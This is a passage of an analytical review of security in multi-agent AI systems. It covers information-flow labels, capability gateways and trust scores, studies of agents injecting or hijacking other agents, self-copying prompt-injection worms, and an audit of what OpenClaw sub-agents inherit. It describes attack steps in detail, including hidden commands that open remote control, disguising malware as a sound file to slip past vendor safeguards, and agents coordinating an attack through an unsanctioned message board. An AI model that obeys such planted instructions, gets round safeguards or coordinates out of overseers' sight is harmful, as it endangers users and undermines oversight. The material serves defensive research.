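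The summary keeps these labels even if it repeats no phrase from either source. Nobody can yet trace exactly which parts of a model's context shaped its output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of the whole context. If the planner reads the summary, everything it writes afterwards is also labeled secret and untrusted. A policy that accepts consequential actions only from a trusted context would stop the planner from ordering a release. This fixes the main flaw in trust by rank, because a stranger's claim stays untrusted no matter how many agents repeat it.

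The drawback is that labels spread quickly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Groups of agents are especially prone to it, since each message carries its sender's labels into another context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests soft labels that estimate how much information from each source an output contains. These would let more work continue, but without the guarantee that strict labels provide.

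FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, slows the spread by hiding data from the planner. It stores an untrusted result in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading it. If the planner needs information from the result, a separate model without tools reads it and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a planted instruction, so a policy may accept it.

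Zhou and Zhang object that one bit can still settle an important question. If the planner checks whether a draft is approved for external release, a "yes" from an untrusted document could lead it to send out confidential data. Restricting the format of an answer does not give its source the authority to decide. The objection is sound, but it applies more to questions about approval than to questions of fact, and a policy could treat the two differently.

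Labels also miss some leaks. FIDES tracks data that passes directly into a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If a secret determines which of two publicly visible tools an agent uses, each call can reveal one bit. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would forbid almost any public action after the agent read a secret.

Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to track influence more closely, including when information is reworded, affects decisions or persists in memory between sessions. They report that their tool, NeuroTaint, detects these flows substantially better than FIDES on a benchmark they built. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help investigators find a leak but does not block one.

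### Authorizing every action

In a "zero trust" system, a request's origin is no reason to trust it, so the system checks each request when it arrives, even if the sender is another agent with a good record. Under AgentCap, agents may exchange any messages the harness allows, but a message does not grant permission to act.

AgentCap's sample banking policy allows an agent to send money only if it declares a permitted purpose and already holds permission to check the balance. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the account number comes only from an invoice the agent read, the gateway refuses the payment, even though paying bills is a permitted purpose. The gateway also refuses to grant any permission that would complete a forbidden combination of permissions in the session.

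A compromised agent can do only what the policy allows, whatever the model decides, provided that every call passes through the gateway and the policy is correct. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Each test was run only once, so small differences mean little.

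Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded through gaps in the policy, such as a tool argument it did not protect. Others aimed only to make the agent write a particular text, which a gateway for tool calls does not examine. These text-only attacks matter more in a group, where agents rely on what other agents write. A compromised tester can call no tools and still report that all the tests passed. The planner then publishes the release, and the gateway approves it because the planner's permissions are valid.

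A system could close this gap by checking an agent's claim that the tests passed against its own record of the test run. The agent's permission to run the tests does not show that they passed. But many messages, such as a planner's judgement that a design is sound, have no such record, so a gateway cannot easily check them.

### Trust scores

The rules described so far can work without using an agent's history. A trust score uses that history, rising or falling according to the agent's behaviour. In *DynaTrust*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a trust score to defend against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears.

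DynaTrust gives each agent a trust score of α/(α + β), where α is the accumulated evidence of safe behaviour and β the evidence of unsafe behaviour. A small model screens every instruction one agent sends to another and refers doubtful ones to a jury of other agents, whose votes are weighted by their trust scores and stated confidence. An unsafe instruction adds much more to the sender's β than a safe one adds to its α. If the sender's score falls below 0.3, the system isolates it and starts a replacement with the same role, an empty memory and a clean score.

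Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on coding tasks in four multi-agent frameworks with five models. They compared it with a rule that isolates an agent after one failed check. They call this rule "zero-trust", but it is harsher than authorizing each action because it removes the agent as well as refusing the request.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
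| None | 0% | 85.4% | None |
| Isolation after one failure | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The score therefore avoided most of the disruption with little loss of security. Models make occasional mistakes, and a system that removes an agent after every mistake soon disrupts its own work.

A trust score that falls slowly can also leave an attacker trusted for too long. In one trial of 100 turns, an agent attacked as early as turn 7, but its score did not fall below the threshold until turn 69. The formula also tolerates more unsafe acts from an agent with a long good record, which a sleeper agent accumulates before it attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsafe act counts ten times as much as a safe one. An agent with α = 9 and β = 1 drops below 0.3 after three unsafe acts, while an agent with α = 99 and β = 1 does so after 24.

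AgentCap, which also keeps a score, limits this advantage by multiplying the score by 0.7 after each anomaly. Three anomalies in a row lower an agent's score from the default of 0.8 to 0.274, which is low enough for isolation. An agent with a perfect score is isolated after four in a row. An attacker can still wait between attempts, because 79 normal actions at the default recovery rate restore the default score after one anomaly.

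Scores work better against repeated misbehaviour than against a single irreversible act, such as publishing an access token, which takes only one post. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their jury depends on most members being honest. Colluding agents could approve each other's instructions, and copies of one model might do the same without colluding because they tend to share mistakes.

### Who or what is the principal

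Ranks, permissions and scores have to be assigned to someone or something, such as a user, a task or an agent. The choice hardly matters when a single agent does one task for one user, but it matters in a group, where several agents may share a user or a task.

South and colleagues root trust in the user, so that a service can trace each action to an accountable person. The service must therefore be able to identify when an agent is acting. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts impersonation, where the service receives only the user's identity, with "on behalf of" tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

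If the tester acts for the coder, which acts for the planner, a token that names only the user and the tester omits the other agents that shaped the request. Muruaga therefore treats the whole chain, bound to one session, as the subject of authorization. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls a similar idea a "composite principal" and gives it only the permissions that every member of the chain holds. This protects against confused deputies, because an agent with broad permissions cannot use them for a caller that lacks them. But a chain leaves out sibling agents, so shared budgets and forbidden combinations have to be defined for the whole group.

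The coder and the tester need different permissions even if they run on the same weights. Zhou and Zhang note that tasks that share a model can differ in identity and in what the user has authorized. The useful unit for permissions is therefore the running copy together with its task. AgentCap ties each token to a particular agent and session, and its gateway checks which agent presents the token.

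This works only if the system can tell the copies apart. If a sub-agent has copied its parent's context and tokens, a service that identifies callers by their tokens alone cannot distinguish the sub-agent from its parent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result in which a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent downstream of it.

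However, a single running copy is too small a unit for predicting behaviour, because copies share weaknesses. DynaTrust's replacement agents start with a clean score, which makes sense if the fault lay in the old agent's memory, but if training put the fault into the weights, the replacement has it too. An agent that can spawn others could exploit the same rule by giving risky work to new sub-agents with clean scores. A safer design would count a sub-agent's misconduct against its parent and treat repeated faults among copies as a fault of the model.

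Treating a group as one principal also requires a gateway that monitors all its members. An operator can set this up for its own agents but not for another company's. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently administered agents to future work.

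## Experiments in which one agent attacks or misleads another

Labels, gateways and trust scores are worth using only if agents obey hostile messages from other agents. Researchers have tested this since 2024, usually by planting an instruction where one agent will read it and recording what the other agents do. Most of them used models that developers have since replaced, so many of the figures are out of date.

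### A command passed on by another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) found that all 18 models they tested ran malware when another agent asked, including models that had refused when the instruction came from a user or a retrieved document. The models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test system had two agents. One answered users' questions by searching a collection of documents. It had no terminal, but it could send requests to a second agent that did. The attack had five steps:

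1. The researchers hid an instruction in a document, in tiny white letters on a white background.
2. An ordinary user asked about the document's subject, and the search agent retrieved it.
3. The search agent could not run the command itself, so it sent the command to the terminal agent.
4. The terminal agent ran the command, which gave the attacker remote control of the virtual machine.
5. The search agent gave the user a correct answer, with no sign that anything was wrong.

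For comparison, the researchers attacked a single agent that had a terminal, either through the user's message or through a poisoned document. They tested each model on six versions of each attack, combining three commands with two covering messages, and ran each version up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded.

Reaching 100% is not hard with as many as 18 chances per model. Lupinacci and colleagues also list the outcome for every model and version, a total of 108 combinations for each route. The combined results are less dramatic.

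| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once | Combinations of model and version that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

By this count, the models obeyed the other agent only slightly more often than they obeyed the user. Most of the difference came from a few models that seldom obeyed the user. Llama 4 obeyed the user in none of the six versions and the other agent in four. Claude 4 Opus obeyed the user in two and the other agent in five, and Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed the user in one and the other agent in four. Five models obeyed the other agent less often than the user.

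Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. They argue that because the agents were built identically, only trust could explain the result. But the wording changed along with the sender. The user's message and the poisoned document both added text around the command. One replaced letters with digits, and the other demanded in capitals that the agent run the command without asking permission. When another agent made the request, the terminal agent received only the command. A cautious model may have refused the user because the message looked like an attack, and obeyed the agent because the request looked like routine work.

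The study tested only the wrapped command from the user and the bare command from the agent. Separating the two effects would also require testing the bare command from a user and the wrapped command from an agent. The system prompts differed too, since the terminal agent's prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete operations.

A follow-up test also suggests that trust isn't the whole explanation. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool that could only run "ping", a command that checks whether another computer responds, and tried to get a second command to run by adding it after the computer's address. When the text came from a user or a document, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all passed the whole string to the tool and the attack worked, but when another agent sent it, they used only the address and the attack failed. The attack worked again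 when the researchers used a tool whose ordinary options include running other programs.

The follow-up fits better with the researchers' other explanation, that models treat having a tool as permission to use it. If models simply trusted other agents more, the agent's request should have been the most dangerous with the ping tool too. An operator would gain more from limiting the terminal agent's tools than from teaching it to distrust the search agent, if models do treat access as permission.

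### Hijacked control flow

The terminal agent in that experiment was doing its normal job of running commands for another agent. An attacker can also change which agent acts. Triedman and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this hijacking and distinguish it from ordinary prompt injection, which targets one agent's reasoning rather than the system's control flow (the order in which agents run and how that order is decided). In hijacking, the planted text manipulates the information agents use to coordinate, so the system hands work to an agent the user never meant to involve.

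Triedman and colleagues report that hijacking succeeded against models and frameworks that had withstood earlier attacks. According to Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, hijacking worked even when individual agents had strong defences or recognized the attacker's text as unsafe. This may be because an agent can notice a problem and still forward the text to another agent that acts on it.

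In 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published working demonstrations of attacks on multi-agent systems. The basic target had an orchestrator and two other agents, one that browsed the web and one that ran code. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, text on the page caused the browsing agent to pass malicious code to the code agent. In another demonstration, the planted text came from a tool whose name suggested that it made search results safe.

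Two of the demonstrations depend on memory. In one, a page asks the browsing agent to save a user preference for sending any code it finds straight to the code agent. Nothing harmful happens until the user later visits a page that contains code. The other uses a loop between the agents:

1. The browsing agent reads a page and passes its code to the code agent.
2. The code agent runs it, which creates a new web page, and then asks the browsing agent to visit that page.
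3. The browsing agent visits the page and saves the malicious preference.
4. The user later asks about an unrelated page, and the browsing agent sends its code to be run.

A test that checks one request at a time would miss both attacks, because the request that plants the preference may look successful and the later request contains no attempt to change the agent's memory.

Trail of Bits also added a model to check incoming web content for attacks. The check failed when the instruction was in the web address, because its designers had assumed that hostile text would come only from web pages. The firm concludes that security checks belong in the code that coordinates the agents, not in any one agent. It reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they work.

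### Success rates in a group of six

Paul and Nandy (2026) report attack success rates in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a system of six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Each agent's system prompt told it to reject unauthorized requests. They tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts for each, and revised texts that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

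| Where the planted instruction arrives | Types of attack | Success rate | Success rate with four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Output of a tool | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Message from another agent | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination of the group | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Among the attacks through messages, planting instructions in an agent's reply worked 36% of the time, imitating a system message 34%, and burying the recipient's own instructions under a very long message 28%. Making an agent request work from agents outside the planned chain of delegation worked least often, at 26%.

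In Paul and Nandy's study, tool output was more dangerous than a message from another agent, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues found that agents were more persuasive than documents. The studies measured different things, and Paul and Nandy's agents had explicit instructions to refuse. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat it as established that language models place extra trust in other agents.

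An outsider has to compromise one agent before using it to attack another. Poisoned documents fooled the retrieval agent 48% of the time. If the 36% rate for poisoned replies applies only once an agent is compromised, the two steps together would succeed about 17% of the time.

These numbers are rough. With 50 attempts, sampling error alone means that a measured rate of 36% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Paul and Nandy ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates, so a typical result would be lower. They presented the study at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, but all three models date from 2024.

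The results with defences need more caution. Paul and Nandy give an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences in place, but the rates for the four categories average only 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. They also report that cryptographically signing messages and recording each message's origins cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising because a compromised agent can sign its messages too. The result may depend on how the tests inserted the hostile text.

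### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can reach many agents by writing an instruction that tells each recipient to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that such instructions can spread through a group of agents like a computer virus. Groups were highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their communications. The paper's proposed defence, LLM Tagging, significantly reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards.

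Later researchers built attacks that last longer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) criticizes Prompt Infection and an earlier demonstration, Morris II, for relying on manually written attacks that were limited to specific applications and did not persist between sessions. It presents an automated worm that spreads through files between different agent frameworks. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a similar attack in which an agent writes the hostile instruction into a workspace file that its framework loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent adds a copy to its messages in shared channels. If a recipient resists, the worm tries again with different wording. Write-protecting configuration files, a measure like those NVIDIA recommends for a single agent, should prevent the infection from becoming permanent.

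OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its more recent models were vulnerable to self-copying instructions. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), each attack had to make an agent perform an unwanted task and copy the attack into its output.

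In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that hidden text in the email told the agent to reply only in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent complied, so its reply carried the same instruction to the recipient. In another, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. An attack on the messaging service Slack led an agent through a series of seemingly relevant messages to the harmful instruction.

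The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls. Each example shows one agent copying the attack, but none shows a second agent reading that copy and making another. Because GPT-Red was searching specifically for self-copying attacks, the examples cannot show how common such attacks are. OpenAI has since added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals when it helps train new models.

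Radware, a security company, found a related flaw in a deployed product. A hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT use the victim's connected inbox to spread the attack. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in December 2025.

### Chains, stars and fully connected groups

How agents are connected affects how far a hostile instruction can spread. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a star, an orchestrator exchanges messages with every worker, but the workers do not contact one another. In a fully connected group, every agent can contact every other. Trail of Bits notes that Triedman and colleagues hijacked systems with several arrangements, and Lee and Tiwari show that limiting who sees which messages does not by itself stop the spread. Neither finding gives a rate of spread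 for each arrangement, but a simple calculation shows what to expect.

In a hypothetical group of six agents, one is compromised. Each compromised agent sends the instruction once to every agent it can contact, and each message independently has a 36% chance of working, which is Paul and Nandy's rate for poisoned replies.

| Shape and starting point | Other agents compromised, on average | Chance that all six are compromised |
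|---|---|---|
| Chain, from the first agent | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| Star, from a worker | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| Star, from the orchestrator | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| Fully connected, from any agent | 3.7 | 49% |

A chain and a star of six agents both have five links, and all five must carry the instruction to compromise the whole group. The chance of that is 0.36⁵, wherever the attack starts. The star is still more exposed than the chain because a compromised orchestrator reaches every worker directly. A fully connected group has 15 links, so an instruction that fails on one route can arrive by another.

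Repeated attempts weaken the advantage of having few links. If an agent can try each link five times, with the same chance of success each time, the success rate per link rises from 36% to 89%. An instruction that starts at the top of the chain then reaches all six agents 57% of the time. A worm that rewords its request after each refusal therefore makes the shape of the group matter less, as does a shared package store, which links every agent to every other.

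### The cost of suspicion

Making agents suspicious of one another can slow the spread, but it also interferes with their work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) call this problem a security tax in their paper *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) defines the tax as an observed trade-off in which stronger controls and monitoring reduce harmful behaviour but make collaboration less efficient and tasks less successful.

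The trade-off is hard to avoid because agents also delegate legitimate work by giving each other instructions. A planner's request to run a build script may look exactly the same whether or not an attacker has compromised the planner. If the recipient refuses the request in both cases, it blocks the attack but also leaves the legitimate job undone.

Even a small error rate adds up when agents exchange many messages. One of Paul and Nandy's defences, a classifier that looks for instructions hidden in data, wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless inputs. Their typical job involves 15 messages between agents, so if the errors are independent, about 30% of jobs would have at least one harmless message flagged. Paul and Nandy report that their defences add 225 milliseconds to a job that takes 4.8 seconds, but they do not report how many ordinary jobs still succeed, which matters more than the delay.

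### From a test to a deployment

Newer models may resist these attacks better, though the evidence is mixed. Lupinacci and colleagues found that larger open models resisted attacks from users and documents somewhat more often than smaller ones, but the larger group had only three models. They also cite Lee and Tiwari's finding that more powerful models carry out a self-copying attack more effectively. A stronger model may be both harder to fool and more dangerous once an attacker succeeds.

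Training against specific attacks seems to help more reliably than increasing model size. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August 2026 figures for the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red. Instructions hidden in emails, tool responses and other material that agents read succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and did not track attacks from one agent to the next.

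TechRepublic cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system. They measure how often attacks succeed after reaching the model, and most emails and documents contain no attack. But 20 independent attempts, each with a 3.77% chance of success, would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

The tests on groups of agents gave the attacker less freedom. Paul and Nandy used a fixed set of texts, and they cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the best available defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. Their rate of 4.2% is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. Lupinacci and colleagues erred in the opposite direction by giving their agents only a brief instruction to work securely, without the extra defences a careful operator would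 add.

The results are also hard to apply to larger systems, because the experiments with detailed figures used only two or six agents. Paul and Nandy say their method of detecting unusual message patterns may need approximations in a system with hundreds of agents. Hostile text can spread by more routes in a larger group, but it may also get lost in long contexts or be cut from summaries, and a test with six agents cannot show which effect is stronger.

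The hostile instructions in these tests also came from researchers or from a model trained to attack, so the experiments cover compromised agents but not misaligned ones. An agent that misleads other agents to finish its own task would choose its own arguments and could change them when they failed. Evidence on agents influencing one another without an outside attacker comes mainly from incidents. For example, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face.

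## Audits of what sub-agents inherit from their parents

In most of the experiments above, hostile text reached an agent in a message or a document. It can also reach a sub-agent in context copied from its parent, and how much is copied depends on the framework.

### What passes to a child at spawn

When a planner agent spawns a tester, the harness may give the tester only a task description, or it may copy the planner's whole conversation, including every web page and tool result. Many harnesses add standing instructions, such as a repository file that explains how to build the project. The tester also needs tools, which may be the planner's full set or a shorter list for testers. It may have credentials that nobody mentioned, if the harness looks them up in a store that both agents share. It works on files either in the planner's working directory or in a separate copy.

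Extra tools and credentials increase the damage that an inherited instruction can do. Attenuation does little to limit this damage, because it still allows a tester to have an exact copy of the planner's permissions.

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) audited inheritance in three open-source agent frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They ran their tests on OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent that people can message on chat services such as Discord.

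### A tree of agents and three rules

Cai and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a tree. The main agent is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, such as retrieval or verification, and a set of permissions, which may include spawning or stopping a child, messaging other agents or talking to the user. Session-based sub-agents hold a continuing conversation with a user or a parent, while task-oriented sub-agents do one job from a prepared prompt and return the result.

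Each sub-agent also has one of three memory modes. It inherits all of its parent's memory, a part the parent selects, or none. Memory here includes the conversation and anything the agent has saved.

The model has three invariants, which are conditions that a correct framework never breaks. In the table, *a* and *b* are agents.

| Question | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Who may stop whom? | *a* may stop *b* only if *a* has permission to stop agents and is either *b*'s parent or the main agent |
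| What memory may a child *b* of parent *a* hold? | All inherited: memory(*b*) ⊆ memory(*a*). Part inherited: memory(*b*) ⊆ selected(*a*, *b*). None inherited: memory(*b*) = ∅ |
| Which resources may a role use? | access(*b*) ⊆ resources(role(*b*)) |

Taken literally, the memory rule would prevent a child from learning anything new, so it makes sense only as a limit on what the child holds when it is created. In deeper trees, the stopping rule lets an agent in the middle stop its children but not its grandchildren, although the paper's text gives parents authority over all their descendants. The tree also records only which agent created which, so the model has no link between two siblings that can influence each other by writing to the same file.

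### Four violations in OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw 3.13 in a container with mostly default settings but switched on command-line access. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent, for example through prompt injection, and asked how far the harm could spread. They excluded attacks on the host, its operating system and the surrounding network.

OpenClaw broke the memory rule by giving children far more than they needed. In practice, a new session-based sub-agent received its parent's chat history and tool settings, and it could fall back on the parent's login credentials. The researchers demonstrated the copying with a harmless trigger:

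1. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", and checked that it did.
2. They had it spawn a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the sub-agent about the file or the trigger.
3. They changed the contents of the file.
4. They sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", and it read out the new contents.

An attacker's instruction could spread in the same way to every descendant that starts with a full copy. A task-oriented sub-agent would receive it only if the parent included it in the prepared prompt. Cai and colleagues also conclude that inheritance is "live", but their test does not fully support this. The changed file shows only that the sub-agent read the current version instead of repeating old text from the copied conversation, not that later changes to the parent's memory reach the child. In their account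 of stale context, the researchers assume that such changes do not reach it.

The resource rule failed because OpenClaw did not match tools to roles. By default, a sub-agent received every tool except four for managing sessions, so it had the shell, the browser and all installed plugins. For the test, the researchers disguised a program as a sound file, payload.mp3, to get past the model vendor's safeguards. They spawned a sub-agent with a prompt unrelated to running commands, then told it to make the file executable, run it and set it to start at every login. The sub-agent did all three, and the program ran again after a reboot.

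The four tools withheld from sub-agents by default included the one for spawning agents. A sub-agent therefore could not create children of its own, so contamination of "every descendant" would have stopped one level below the main agent.

Stale context arises because a child copies its parent's memory at the moment of spawning. If a planner reads a planted instruction and then spawns a tester, the tester keeps the instruction even after the user removes it from the planner's context. A child can also miss a legitimate correction, such as when the user tells the planner to leave a database alone after the coder has started work on it.

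The test for this violation measured a slightly different fault, in which a check goes out of date before anyone relies on it. The main agent read a shared file containing the word SAFE and recorded that it had verified the file. A sub-agent meanwhile replaced the word with COMPROMISED, but the record of a successful check remained. Programmers have long known this fault, and it can occur between agents that have inherited nothing from each other. Cai and colleagues report no test in which a parent withdrew an instruction and its child kept following it, though the copying they describe makes that outcome likely.

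The test of authority to stop agents used two siblings spawned by the main agent. BTC Reporter, a session-based agent, was to report the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes. BTC Tracker, a task-oriented agent, was to update the price every 10 seconds for an hour. The researchers told the Reporter to stop the Tracker. The Reporter found and stopped the Tracker without asking their parent, which broke the first invariant.

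Cai and colleagues attribute the stop to the Reporter's "reasoning layer rather than a discrete tool invocation". But a model can act only through its harness, so some tool must have carried out the stop, and the paper does not identify it. The remedy depends on which tool the Reporter used. If it used one of OpenClaw's own commands, the framework could check which agent called it. If it ended the job from the shell, the operator would have to restrict the shell or put the siblings in separate sandboxes.

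The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or the success rate for any of the four tests. One success is enough to show that OpenClaw lacked a check, but not to estimate how often an attack would work.

### Five more models and two more frameworks

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. They report that all five reproduced the main behaviours, but give no separate results for each model. They conclude that the faults lie in the framework and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

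The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. OpenClaw copies the conversation and passes the tools to the sub-agent whichever model it runs. But the model must still act on what it receives, and the vendor's safeguards had enough effect that the researchers had to disguise a file name. Although five models complied, another might refuse some of the steps.

Hermes and Agent Zero have only task-oriented sub-agents, which removes some of the opportunities for attack.

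| Violation | OpenClaw 3.13 | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Child inherits the parent's full memory | Yes | No, only what the parent includes in the prompt |
| No match between roles and resources | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
| Child keeps stale context | Yes | Yes |
| Sibling can stop sibling | Yes | Does not apply |

Hermes also asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords, so this check depends on the user's judgment. The paper compares how the two frameworks work and describes no attack on either. Cai and colleagues credit Hermes's better results more to missing features than to deliberate security design. If Hermes later added session-based sub-agents, it could introduce the violations it now avoids.

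### A registry, a filter and a revocation log

Cai and colleagues propose three mechanisms and argue that these would have blocked the attacks. They report no tests of the mechanisms, so there are no figures for how much delay these would add or how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

The registry lists what each sub-agent may do. When a parent spawns a child, it enters the permissions and resources the child's role requires, and it cannot grant any it lacks itself. The framework checks every later action against the child's entry and refuses anything not listed there. Permission to stop an agent applies only to a specific child, so BTC Reporter would not have had permission to stop BTC Tracker, and a joke-telling agent would have had no shell access because its role does not require it.

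Nobody can change a child's registry entry after the spawn, so a planted instruction can't widen the child's permissions, but an operator can't narrow them either. To remove one permission from a running child, the operator would have to stop it, so the child's permissions can go stale just as its context can. A registry that let only the parent or the operator remove permissions, and let nobody add them, would avoid this problem.

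The framework would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each segment's sensitivity as public, task-local or privileged. A sub-agent would receive only the segments its role is cleared to see. In the popcorn test, the trigger would have been labeled task-local, which is above the joke-teller's clearance, so that sub-agent would never have received it.

This filter protects secrets better than it stops attacks. Text from a public web page is not sensitive, so it could reasonably get the lowest sensitivity label and pass to every child, along with any instructions an attacker planted in it. To block those instructions, the filter would need a second label for trustworthiness, like the integrity labels in information-flow control. Cai and colleagues leave the accuracy of labelling to future work.

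The revocation log is meant to correct children that are already running. It is a shared record that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones. Suppose a planner passes a segment of its memory to a tester at 10:00 and finds a planted instruction in that segment at 10:05:

1. The planner adds an entry that revokes the segment.
2. Before acting on anything in the segment, the tester searches the log for a revocation later than 10:00.
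3. It finds the entry and disregards the segment.

A compromised tester might skip the search, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the framework itself runs the check whenever an agent tries to commit a change. As defined, the check looks only for revocations, but the proposed fix for the shared-file test depends on the log's record of an update. The check would therefore have accepted the outdated verification.

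### The defaults of current products

By March 2026, most coding agents supported sub-agents (Willison, 2026). The makers' documentation describes how they intend inheritance to work, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the software enforces it. The comparison below uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenClaw's own documentation, both from autumn 2026, and the May 2026 version of *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide for Codex. The numerical defaults for Codex come from *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent summary from the same month.

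| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting context | Fresh, usually with the project's instruction files | A separate thread with its own instructions | Fresh for ordinary sub-agents, a copy for those bound to a chat thread |
| Files and sandbox | The parent's working directory | The parent's sandbox policy | The parent's sandbox setting |
| Tools | The parent's, minus a short list | The parent's tool servers, unless the child's definition names others | Those the parent's restrictions allow, minus a fixed list |
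| Limits | A maximum depth, at which the child can no longer spawn | Depth 1, with 6 threads open at once | Depth 5, with 5 active children per agent |

#### Context and credentials

A sub-agent that starts with a fresh context doesn't receive an instruction planted in its parent's context unless the parent repeats it in the task description. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes sub-agents as starting without the conversation's history. Claude Code also offers forks, which reuse the parent's prompt and receive the same tools.

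According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, OpenClaw still copies the parent's transcript by default only when a sub-agent is bound to a chat thread. The copy includes completed tool results, and the caller can ask for a clean context instead. These sub-agents closely match the session-based ones in the audit, so the popcorn trigger would probably still reach them. If the sub-agent runs on Codex, any secrets in the copied tool output are left unmasked.

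Starting a sub-agent with a clean context does not separate its credentials from its parent's. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* explains that shared login profiles remain available to every agent and that no setting isolates an agent from them. The fallback that Cai and colleagues criticized is therefore part of the documented design.

#### Files and sandboxes

In Claude Code, a sub-agent edits the same files as its parent unless its definition asks for a separate worktree, an isolated copy of the repository. For sub-agents in a worktree, Claude Code blocks shell commands that would redirect Git into the main copy. This protects the repository from a careless sub-agent, but unlike a sandbox, a worktree does not by itself limit access to the network or to credentials.

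Codex children inherit a fairly strict policy if the user has kept the defaults. As of March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex* describes network access as off by default and the sandbox as usually confining a local agent to its workspace. This protects the rest of the machine, but siblings in one workspace can still change each other's files. A child's definition can set a tighter limit, and OpenAI gives the example of a code-exploring agent with read-only access. That limit may not last, because the software applies the parent's current settings after the child's own, according to the HexDocs guide to a third-party Codex toolkit. A user who loosens the parent's sandbox during a session may therefore loosen it for a read-only child too.

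Sandboxing is optional in OpenClaw. A child inherits its parent's sandboxing arrangement by default. If the caller requires a sandbox, OpenClaw refuses to spawn the child without one.

#### Tools and definitions

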